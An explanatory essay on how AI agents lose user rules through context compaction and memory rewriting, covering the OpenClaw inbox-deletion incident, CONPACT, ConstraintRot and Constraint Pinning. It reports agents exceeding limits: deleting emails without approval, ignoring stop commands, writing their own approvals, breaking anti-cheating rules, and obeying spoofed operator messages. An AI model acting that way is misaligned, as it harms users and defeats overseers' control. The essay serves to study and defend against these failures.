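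*Avalon-M1* (2026) gives clearer evidence for punishment. It reports tests of a model at successive points in its training. Without a punishment stage, average contributions reached 81% of the endowment and then fell to 31%. With one, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The high contributions may come from expecting punishment rather than from having received it, and the model's weights changed between tests, so the result doesn't show an agent with fixed weights learning from a sanction. But it shows that the failures with small Qwen models don't apply to language models in general.

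### Keeping a rule or keeping a grievance

The results suggest that what a memory of norms contains matters more than how far back it goes. Suppose the office assistant keeps a log of its dealings with the colleague who said "Not here, please." The log records that she objected to one post, ignored two others and declined to share some figures. A model that continues the pattern may retaliate by becoming less helpful to her, without learning which channel to use. This may be a good reason to keep breaches out of the notes, as the norm-writing prompt in the cultural study did.

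An agent that deletes the incidents and keeps only the rule can't go back and check whether it understood the rebuke. Replacing bad conduct with invented good conduct, as in the experiment, would be worse, because the agent could no longer recognise someone who really was exploiting it. A more honest option is to include in the record the times when things went well. The game logs already did so, but a harness that saves only complaints would not. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting and summaries as topics for future work, but a summary can lose the rule as well as the grievance.

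These games are only weak evidence about norms. Nobody told the agents that the group expected them to contribute, and *The Memory Curse* prompted them to maximise their own payoff, so defecting broke no rule they knew of. An agent that did know the rule might read the same eighty rounds as a list of violations and keep complying. Adding a sentence to the prompt that states the norm would test this.

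The experiments on history length tested none of the strongest models of late 2026, and most of the models they did test are small. The oldest, Mistral-7B, dates from 2023. The declines also depended on the game as much as on the model, so it is hard to predict how a current model would behave.

Using identical players also makes the results harder to interpret. If a model tends to answer defection with defection, its copy does too, so one mistaken defection can set off retaliation that lasts the rest of the game. A more forgiving partner might have stopped it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also points out that, among copies, an agent that responds to its situation can look the same as one that follows a fixed rule. The steady 100% rates may therefore come from models that understood the value of cooperating, or from models that would have cooperated whatever the record contained.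 An office assistant would mostly deal with people, who, unlike the players in these games, can apologise or explain why they refused.

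## The inbox deletion and the instruction that compaction dropped

Unlike the short records in those games, the context of an agent on a long job eventually fills up, and the harness has to compact it. In February 2026, a well-publicised accidental inbox deletion drew attention to the fact that compaction can drop a user's instructions.

### The incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. In posts from 23 February that Willison (2026) quotes, she says she had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

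Yue's screenshots show her trying to stop the agent from her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes.

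Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. In its apology, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Dataconomy puts the number at over 200, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* puts it in the thousands. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

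Yue says that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis, and the screenshots Willison describes show commands and messages, not the compaction summary. When someone suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

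A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Perhaps the harness didn't pass her messages to the model until a series of commands had finished, but this is a guess.

Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. According to the transcript in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question had repeated the instruction, so this answer doesn't show that the instruction had survived compaction. The agent added that it had already written a hard rule into its memory file, MEMORY.md: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". The screenshot shows only that the agent claimed to have saved the rule, not that the file contained it.

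If the agent did save the new rule, it recorded the lesson only after a rebuke, and the rule was much broader than the original instruction. Yue had asked for suggestions about one inbox, and the rule prohibited autonomous bulk operations on email, messages, calendars and anything else external. She may have welcomed the broader rule, but Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was also archiving old email in other accounts for her at the time, which the rule would have required it to ask about first.

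The lesson was at least safer in the memory file than the instruction had been in the chat. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, by one of the software's maintainers, explains that compaction removes rules typed into the chat but not those in the memory file.

### Recreating the incident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the software let it list, read and delete emails without approval. The inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. The user asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. After that, the user sent only scripted messages such as "Keep going."

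The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule requiring approval.

The 100 sessions are not independent, because they come from only 20 runs. Each run produced one summary, which Wang and colleagues continued five times with different wording. Before compaction, then, the agent avoided deletions in 20 out of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 14%. The increase after compaction is still unlikely to be due to chance. Each summary accounts for only five sessions, so at least six of the 20 summaries must have led to deletions.

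Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that followed from those five (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that followed from the other 15 (37%). Even without the rule, it usually left the inbox alone, which makes sense because the user had only asked for suggestions. A summary may be more dangerous if it changes the task as well as dropping the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

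They then continued from the same summaries but restated the rule in the user's first message. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote something like an approval itself and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The rule was in the context each time, so these were failures to apply it. One possible reason is that the summary still wrongly described the task as deleting emails, and restating the rule did not always correct that.

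The experiment has no sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the increase could come from the agent being further into a long task. But the difference between summaries with and without the rule suggests that the missing rule explains much of the increase.

### Measuring retention and compliance

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT to test more rules and more ways of compacting. They wrote 15 standing rules, which they call side constraints, such as drafting emails but never sending them, or using metric units. They inserted each rule into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens in each of three scenarios: ordinary chat, tool use and online research. The summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories. The rule went into the user's first message and began with "For the rest of this session", except in tests of position or wording.

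*Retention* is the share of summaries from which a reader could still recover the rule, as judged by GPT-5.4. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and all 50 labels matched.

*Compliance* is measured by following the summary with a request that puts the rule to the test. A model, normally gpt-oss-120b, then chooses between a response that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Some models would choose the compliant response anyway, so Wang and colleagues also calculate an effective retention

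ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_end − c_none)

where c_comp is compliance after compaction, c_none is compliance with the full history but no rule, and c_end is compliance when the rule comes directly after the summary. With gpt-oss-120b as the summariser and OpenClaw's prompt, these were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4% in the tool-use scenario. Compaction thus preserved about 28% of the effect that the rule could have had. The measure is slightly generous. A method that kept none of the rules in the tool-use scenario still scored 7.5%, presumably because a shorter context changes the model's answers even without the rule.

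The table gives retention in per cent. GPT-5.4-mini worked on longer histories of 220,000 tokens and fewer tests.

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
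| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

LLMLingua-2, a method that deletes individual tokens, kept none of the rules. With that result included, the average is 17%, the figure Wang and colleagues give in their abstract. But GPT-5.4-mini kept 50% of the rules on average, while the other methods kept 6%. The study didn't include any flagship models, partly because of the cost, and the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

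OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's is a general request for anything helpful. The section seems to help a lot in tool use and research, but not in chat. Each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as no longer applying. The chat results probably make the problem look worse than it is for someone who spends a long session on one job.

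CONPACT also includes 126 rules that people wrote in GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests for software projects. One told the agent to ignore certain error messages. None of the methods tested retained more than 28.6% of these rules, but GPT-5.4-mini wasn't tested on them. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, far more than it did in the other scenarios, because agents sometimes repeated a rule while they worked.

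Compliance with these natural rules was still between 80% and 86% after compaction. There is no baseline without the rules, but many of them may describe what a competent programmer would do anyway. If so, a model can lose a sensible rule and still follow it from general knowledge, which it couldn't do with an arbitrary norm like the one about the coffee-machine channel.

### Forgetting without compaction

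Some of the loss in compliance happens before compaction. Compliance was 65.1% with the full tool-use history, including the rule, and 46.1% without the rule, so a rule at the start of a long history had only a modest effect. Compliance was 87.7% with summaries that GPT-5.4-mini wrote using OpenClaw's prompt, even though the summarized histories were twice as long. A summary that keeps the rule may work better than the full history because it brings the rule closer to the request.

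Compaction reduced compliance much more when the model had to write its own reply or tool call. For the six rules that Wang and colleagues tested this way, compliance fell from 73.4% with the full history to 31.8% after compaction, only slightly above the 27.8% the model reached without ever seeing the rule. These figures leave out replies that the judge couldn't classify, but the drop is too large for those replies to explain.

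### Length, position, repetition and wording

Rules survived compaction much more often when the history was shorter. In the tool-use scenario, retention reached about 90% with a 10,000-token history. Summaries hardly grew with the history: OpenClaw's prompt produced 533 tokens from 10,000 and 631 from 100,000, so a rule in the longer history had to share nearly the same space with far more material. A harness could compact earlier, but it would then have to compact more often, and each round could lose the rule.

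Rules near the end of the history were retained more often. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use scenario, retention was 36% for a rule in the first user message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last message. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised retention to 59% for a rule in the first message and 70% for one in the middle, but only to 81% for one in the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that retention depends on the distance between the rule and the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end. This is bad for people who set out their rules at the beginning of a job, as Yue did.

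Repeating a rule helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, and those after about thirty added little.

Wording also affected whether a rule survived. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, a plainly stated rule survived in 9.1% of tool-use summaries. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, introducing the rule as an important constraint raised it to 22.0%, and doing both raised it to 24.1%. Survival also varied somewhat with the kind of rule, but no kind survived reliably.

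### Keeping rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues propose storing standing rules in a separate list instead of relying on the summariser to keep them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives and adds any standing rule to the list as a single sentence. Its input also includes the agent's previous message, to give context for phrases like "do that going forward", and the existing list, to avoid duplicates. When the harness compacts the context, it attaches the list to the end of the summary.

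The extractor captured 90.3% of the rules in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Average compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, nearly as high as when the researchers added the correct rule themselves. The extractor needed no training and took at most 13 seconds per history. Adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve the user's rules helped less, raising retention in chat from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

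The test suits the extractor. The extractor's prompt tells it to keep only instructions that would clearly still apply several turns later, after an unrelated question, and to leave out anything that concerns only the current task. Rules that begin with "For the rest of this session" easily meet this standard. Yue's instruction might not, because "don't action until I tell you to" could refer only to that inbox. Running the extractor on the inbox experiment would show whether it keeps the instruction.

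The retention score also doesn't penalise invented rules, so a list with many of them could score as well as an accurate one. Because the extractor only adds to the list, a rule the user has withdrawn stays there, perhaps next to a newer one that contradicts it.

### Lessons inferred from sanctions

In all these experiments, a user stated the rule in words, so applying the results to norms learned from sanctions is an inference.

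A rebuke like "Not here, please" is probably retained less often than the figures for stated rules suggest. The office assistant's colleague doesn't say how long the rule lasts or that it matters, and these were the two kinds of wording that improved retention. The transcript also doesn't contain the rule unless the assistant has put it into words. To keep the lesson, a summariser has to infer the rule or identify the three-word remark as worth quoting.

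A summary might keep the event but not the rule, such as a note that a colleague objected to the report. CONPACT would count this as a loss because its judge looks for a stated instruction. But the assistant could still infer the norm from the note later, so measuring only whether the rule was retained would underestimate what the summary preserved.

Sanctions do have one advantage over opening instructions. People usually respond to an act soon after it happens, so a rebuke can come late in a session, closer to the point where the harness summarises, which makes it more likely to survive. The assistant's reply can also help if it apologises and promises to use the project's channel from now on, because the transcript then contains an explicit rule, much like the rules that the coding agents repeated. But if the assistant has misunderstood the rebuke, its promise preserves the misunderstanding.

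The extractor would probably miss the lesson. It takes rules only from what users write, so it would ignore the assistant's promise. Its prompt also excludes one-off corrections, and "Not here, please" looks like one. Developers could change the prompt to include corrections, but the extractor would then have to infer a norm from two consecutive messages, and it could easily turn a passing complaint into a permanent rule. The models in NormGym often got norms wrong even with 200 steps.

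Compaction could also keep a lesson out of the memory store if it happens before the harness makes its notes. Suppose the rebuke gets into the notes only 25% of the time, the same rate at which the inbox summaries kept the rule. With the other four stages each still succeeding at the invented rate of 90%, the rebuke would change the later posting in about 16% of cases instead of 59%.

If the agent forgets a sanction, the community can repeat it, but only after the agent breaks the norm again. This is a tolerable way to teach an agent which channel to post reports in, but a poor way to teach it not to delete someone's email.

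## Which rules compaction drops and how to protect them

The inbox deletion and CONPACT show that compaction can drop a user's rules, but some losses matter more than others. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that after compaction agents mostly kept to general safety norms but often broke the rules of a particular workplace. In this study and those that follow, users stated the rules in words, so applying the results to norms learned from sanctions is again an inference.

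### Nine rules before and after compaction

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, includes a task much like the office assistant's. Early in the session, the agent reads a rule about how to deliver status reports. It then does a long stretch of harmless work, which the harness compacts. Afterward, the user makes a request that the agent would naturally meet by emailing a status report, which the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the grading doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

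Seven models attempted nine such tasks three times under each condition. While the rule was in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they had never seen the rule, they did what it prohibited in 47% of episodes.

Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Outsiders can deliberately cause a summary to drop a rule, and these figures include episodes in which Chen tried to do so. To check that the missing rule caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out and never when Chen put it back. It also never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the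 history wasn't the cause.

### Local rules and safety norms

This table shows how much violations rose after compaction, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models.

| Rule | Kind | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | local | 67 |
| Email nobody outside the company | local | 62 |
| Deliver status reports the approved way | local | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | local | 43 |
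| Deploy only in the approved region | local | 33 |
| Don't destroy production data | safety | 14 |
| Don't read a secret key | safety | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | safety | 0 |
| Don't turn off audit logging | safety | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the local rules and 6 for the safety norms, but the summaries may not have kept the safety norms any better. Developers train models to refuse to give out social security numbers, so a model will usually refuse even if the summary has lost the rule. A model can only learn from its context that a particular company wants its emails in English.

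Compaction does the most damage to norms that an agent with fixed weights can hold only as text. Arbitrary norms should be the most vulnerable, because the agent can't work them out from general knowledge. Chen points out that safety tests usually probe trained norms, so an agent can pass these tests and still lose the rules of the office where it works.

### Where the rule is and which model summarises it

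Chen put the five local rules in different parts of the context and tested three models. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool output. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness never compacts.

The memory entry did badly because the harness had loaded a copy into the context, where compaction treated it like any other text. A harness can avoid this by loading the entry again after compaction. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code does this with the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which it re-reads from disk after each compaction. Anthropic says that rules that apply only to certain files are summarised away, and return when the agent next opens a matching file. A colleague's rebuke normally reaches an assistant as a message or a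 tool output, so compaction can drop it too.

Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 15-word limit is more realistic than it sounds because Chen's histories were short too. Shrinking 5,900 tokens to 300 words is roughly a fifteenfold reduction, much smaller than the average in CONPACT.

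One compaction method, which keeps the beginning and end of the history, produced no violations because the rule came in the first turn. The same method would cut a rebuke given halfway through a session.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five local rules and 15 episodes per combination. The figures are violation rates in per cent.

| Summariser | DeepSeek-V4 as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
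|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

All three agents did well with GLM's summaries, but GLM did badly with the other models' summaries. Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent. The summariser clearly matters more, but the agent matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in 5 of 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

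GLM's good record also depended on the software around it. When Chen used the summariser from LangMem, a library for agent memory, GLM broke the rules in 14 of 20 episodes. Developers who want to protect local norms should therefore test the summarising model with its prompt, separately from the agent.

### Long jobs with stronger models

ConstraintRot's sessions are short and artificial. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied jobs lasting hours, such as reproducing a research paper's experiments or rebuilding a program from scratch. They set the harness to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 had about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and about two at the highest.

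Judged by scores alone, compaction did little harm to the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to be informative, scored about the same at every setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on the research papers when the harness compacted early.

Rules fared much worse. The program-rebuilding tasks come with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt included a specific instruction to list constraints that should persist. Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 and lost all three in 80% of its summaries.

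The rise in dropped rules over successive compactions probably overstates the rise within a single run. The GPT models compacted far more often than Opus and already dropped more than one rule at the first compaction. The later averages therefore come mostly from the models that dropped the most rules from the start.

Two other experiments avoid this problem, and both found that losses build up. Chen's agents broke the rule in 78% of episodes after four rounds of compaction. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested 20 real sets of instructions for coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly halved their length, under orders to keep every safety rule word for word. It kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. If each round had independently kept 53%, only about 4% would have been left, so a rule that survived once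 was somewhat more likely to survive again. The test was severe, since five halvings leave about 3% of the original text.

### Instructions about how to work

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and judged whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second model.

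The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues likewise found in CONPACT that rules about process survived least. Norms mostly concern how to do things and what not to do, so compaction is more likely to drop them than instructions about what to build.

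Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can recover from disk. After a compaction, an agent rebuilding a program can read its code and test results to see what it has finished and what remains, but those files don't contain the rule against using the internet. The benchmark scores the finished program, so a run that has lost the rule can score as well as one that has kept it.

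This makes the loss hard to notice during the job as well. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it, but scores didn't improve. The file would contain any missing rules, but an agent has little reason to search it when nothing in its context shows that a rule is missing.

They also recalculated the scores, giving zero to every run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for the task, no matter how often the harness compacted. The new scores fell from 0.03 below that average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. But longer runs offer more chances to cheat, and each group contained only a few violations, so the results don't show that compaction caused the drop.

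### Whether agents broke the missing rules

Salle and colleagues tested directly whether agents break rules more often when the summary drops them. Agents did so in both datasets, but either difference could easily be due to chance. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the researchers checked each rule after each compaction, excluding runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents went on to break 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the SWE-chat sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that had been dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that had been kept (19%).

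The gap was wider for instructions about how to work, which are the constraints most like norms. Agents violated 4 of the 7 that the summaries had dropped and 3 of the 19 that they had kept. This is only weak evidence, because there were few cases and one of several categories could show a wide gap by chance.

Some of the cheating also had nothing to do with forgetting. Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides further evidence that a missing rule need not lead to a violation. In 90 trials with five models, no agent proposed an unsafe action, even where the relevant policy was missing or damaged.

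These results are less at odds with Chen's than they look. Chen's final request almost invites the agent to break the rule, while Salle and colleagues counted every rule after every compaction, whether or not the agent had occasion to break it. Many of their rules may also match what a well-trained model would do anyway. The harm from losing a local norm depends on how often the norm applies and how often the agent's default behaviour is wrong. The office assistant posts a report every week, and its default is nearly always wrong when the norm is arbitrary, so Chen's figures are probably the better guide for it.

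### Constraint Pinning

Chen's remedy is Constraint Pinning, in which the harness copies each rule into a separate buffer that compaction doesn't touch. After every compaction, the harness puts the rule back into the context word for word and checks that the new context includes it. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in any of 189 episodes. Pinning didn't make them overcautious either. Three models completed 99% of the permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted context but not pinned. But pinning a rule doesn't correct a summary that misdescribes the task, as some summaries did in the inbox experiment.

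Pinning failed most clearly when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules, which raised violations from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced violations to 10%, but with 60 episodes per condition, that improvement may be due to chance. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish a real operator from an impostor when both reach it through the same stream of text. The harness would need a separate, trusted route for changes to the rules.

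Pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote, and Chen leaves implicit rules out of scope. This excludes most of what an assistant learns from sanctions. If a user objects by saying "Not here, please," pinning the remark would preserve its words but not what the user meant. The assistant first has to infer the norm and state it. Pinning can then protect that statement, even if the inference was wrong.

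### Who decides what to pin

In Claude Code, people make most of these decisions. Anthropic advises users to add a rule to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when they type a correction that they also typed last session. In effect, the user turns a repeated sanction into a permanent rule. This is a sensible filter, but it depends on someone who notices the repetition and can edit the file. The colleague who objected to the status report may be unable to edit it, or may not know it exists.

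The agent can also choose what to save, as Claude Code does when it writes notes from users' corrections that would be useful in a future conversation. It loads the index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of each session and reads the detailed notes only when it needs them. A stored lesson may therefore be missing from the context window.

A separate model can also sort the rules from everything else, as Wang and colleagues' extractor does with users' messages. Zerhoudi and colleagues classify every item in an agent's instructions and notes, then keep rules and procedures unchanged while shortening the rest. This kept 96% of the rules over five rounds of compaction, but they counted only the rules that their classifier had identified, so the figure excludes any it missed.

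Classifiers tend to miss rules phrased as facts. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. GPT-5.4-mini recognised all the rules phrased as commands, but only 62% of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". The note "the company channel is for announcements" has the same form. Recognition rose to 90% when the model instead judged whether removing the item could make some action unsafe. That question works well for allergies but could easily miss a local norm, because no one is in danger when a status report goes to the wrong channel.

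When an agent infers norms from sanctions, pinning a false norm is a bigger risk than forgetting a true one. An agent that forgets a true norm usually gets one more rebuke, whereas a false norm can make it needlessly cautious for months. A harness that pinned every rule a NormGym agent inferred would protect the many false ones along with the real one. This suggests that the harness should keep a newly inferred norm as an ordinary note, with a record of what happened, and pin it only after a second rebuke or a person's confirmation. But it should immediately pin norms about irreversible acts, such as deleting files.

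### Hundreds of norms

Pinning a rule takes up very little of the context window. At 47 tokens each, 300 rules would take 14,100 tokens, or 1.4% of a million-token window. The bigger problem is that models follow long lists less reliably, which is why Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment by Eliav in which five models had to follow between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, however Eliav presented the list. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested up to 500 rules in 2025 and found that the strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

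These tests are harsher than office work. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. But only two or three of an office's norms might apply to any one message, and a 95% success rate on those would be quite useful. Chen also found no violations when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 others. None of these studies tested hundreds of pinned norms of which only a few applied at a time, which is what an assistant in a large company would face.

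Long lists can also make agents less efficient. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with files of standing instructions. The agents generally followed the instructions but took more steps and cost more to run, with no significant change in how often they succeeded.

Models may also stop following pinned rules between compactions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models gradually stop obeying prohibitions as a conversation grows, but keep doing what they were told to do. In a million-token window, a rule could be far behind the latest message before the next compaction brings it forward again. Most rebukes are prohibitions, so it may help to store "post reports in the project's channel" instead of "don't post them in the company channel".

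The harness has to detect when the rules don't all fit in the space reserved for them. In 48 tests that Santos-Grueiro designed to overload that space, ordinary pinning continued without warning in 25 cases with some rules missing. Adding a check beforehand that the full set fit caused a visible stop in all 25. Stopping an office assistant because it has too many etiquette rules would be excessive, but warning an administrator would be reasonable.

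A harness can shorten the list by pinning only the rules that apply to the current task, but then it has to identify them. Zerhoudi and colleagues retrieved all the relevant rules this way when there was room for 50 items, compared with 73% when the best language model made the selection. But their method was sure to do well, because the topic labels it used to select rules also defined which rules were relevant. Rules that a program can check needn't depend on the model's memory. Claude Code lets users block an action even if the model attempts it, which suits a ban on deleting files better than a norm about tone.

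### Norms that change

Pinning keeps a rule word for word, even after the rule no longer applies. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that inherit one-line memories drawn from older records. When a newer record replaces the source, the memory stays the same, and the agent learns of the change only if it looks up the source. Chen's check after compaction wouldn't detect an outdated rule, because it tests only whether the rule is still in the context.

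Protecting against false cancellations makes this harder. In Chen's tests, a notice in a tool output that the policy had been rescinded led to violations in only 2% of episodes. Disregarding a false notice is right, but an agent may also disregard a true one, such as a message it reads in a channel that reports now belong somewhere else. Communities also often change their norms without any announcement, by ceasing to object, which leaves nothing for the harness to detect.

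When a new norm replaces an old one, the old one needs to come off the list. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions and advises users to review their files periodically. Claude Code also records when it last wrote each of its own notes. If each pinned norm included its date and the original rebuke, an administrator could at least see which norms are old and whom to ask about them.

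## What repeated rewriting does to stored lessons

Pinning keeps a rule's exact words, but a harness can pin only some of what an agent learns. It may consolidate the rest into lessons and keep rewriting them as new records come in. In the earlier estimate of a rebuke's chances of survival, each of the thirty-nine updates either kept the note or lost it. But a note can also survive all thirty-nine with a changed meaning, as sometimes happens to a rule in an in-session summary.

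*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, by Dylan Zhang and colleagues, examines how stored lessons become faulty when a model repeatedly rewrites them. Its experiments, like the others discussed here, concern lessons about how to do tasks and involve no sanctions, so applying the results to norms is an inference.

### One update or many

In the loop that Zhang and colleagues study, the agent attempts a task, and a language model then reads the transcript together with the memory store and writes a new version of the store. This is the update M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t) again. The model builds each version on the previous one, including any mistakes in it. Zhang and colleagues compare this streamed process with a single pass over all the transcripts,

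M = U(M_0, {τ_1, …, τ_n})

where M_0 is empty. The evidence is the same either way, so a difference in the results must come from the updating.

Their main test uses puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows ten grids before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the change. The program has to pick out certain objects and then recolour, move or otherwise alter them. The puzzles come in six families, which differ in the objects to pick out, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame.

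GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. Zhang and colleagues then had it consolidate lessons from those 19, with correct solutions supplied, and retested it on them. It solved 18 with lessons from single-pass consolidation and 10 (53%) with lessons from ten rounds of streamed updates.

In one run with repeated rewriting, the store of lessons had shrunk to a single entry, about hollowing out objects inside a frame. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle that only required removing everything of one colour. It failed all ten tests with the entry in its prompt and passed all ten without it.

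The fall from 100% is partly a selection effect. A model that solves a puzzle about half the time will look perfect on the puzzles it happened to solve, and will do worse when it tries them again, whatever its memory contains. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the average was 70.0% after single-pass consolidation and 55.8% after streamed updates. That 14-point gap is a better measure of how much streaming hurts performance, and it is too large to be due to chance.

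The researchers also tested 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, though not in every run. It solved an average of 58.5% of them per run without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation, and 38.5% after ten. Although the average barely fell after the first round, 11 of the puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs. The model must therefore have become more reliable on the other 22, solving them about 83% of the time. An average score can hide such losses, and an assistant whose memory improved most of its habits might still have lost a few norms altogether.

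### The decline in newer agents

Zhang and colleagues also gave four newer models full control of their memory through a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete entries. The table gives the percentage of 50 puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
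| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

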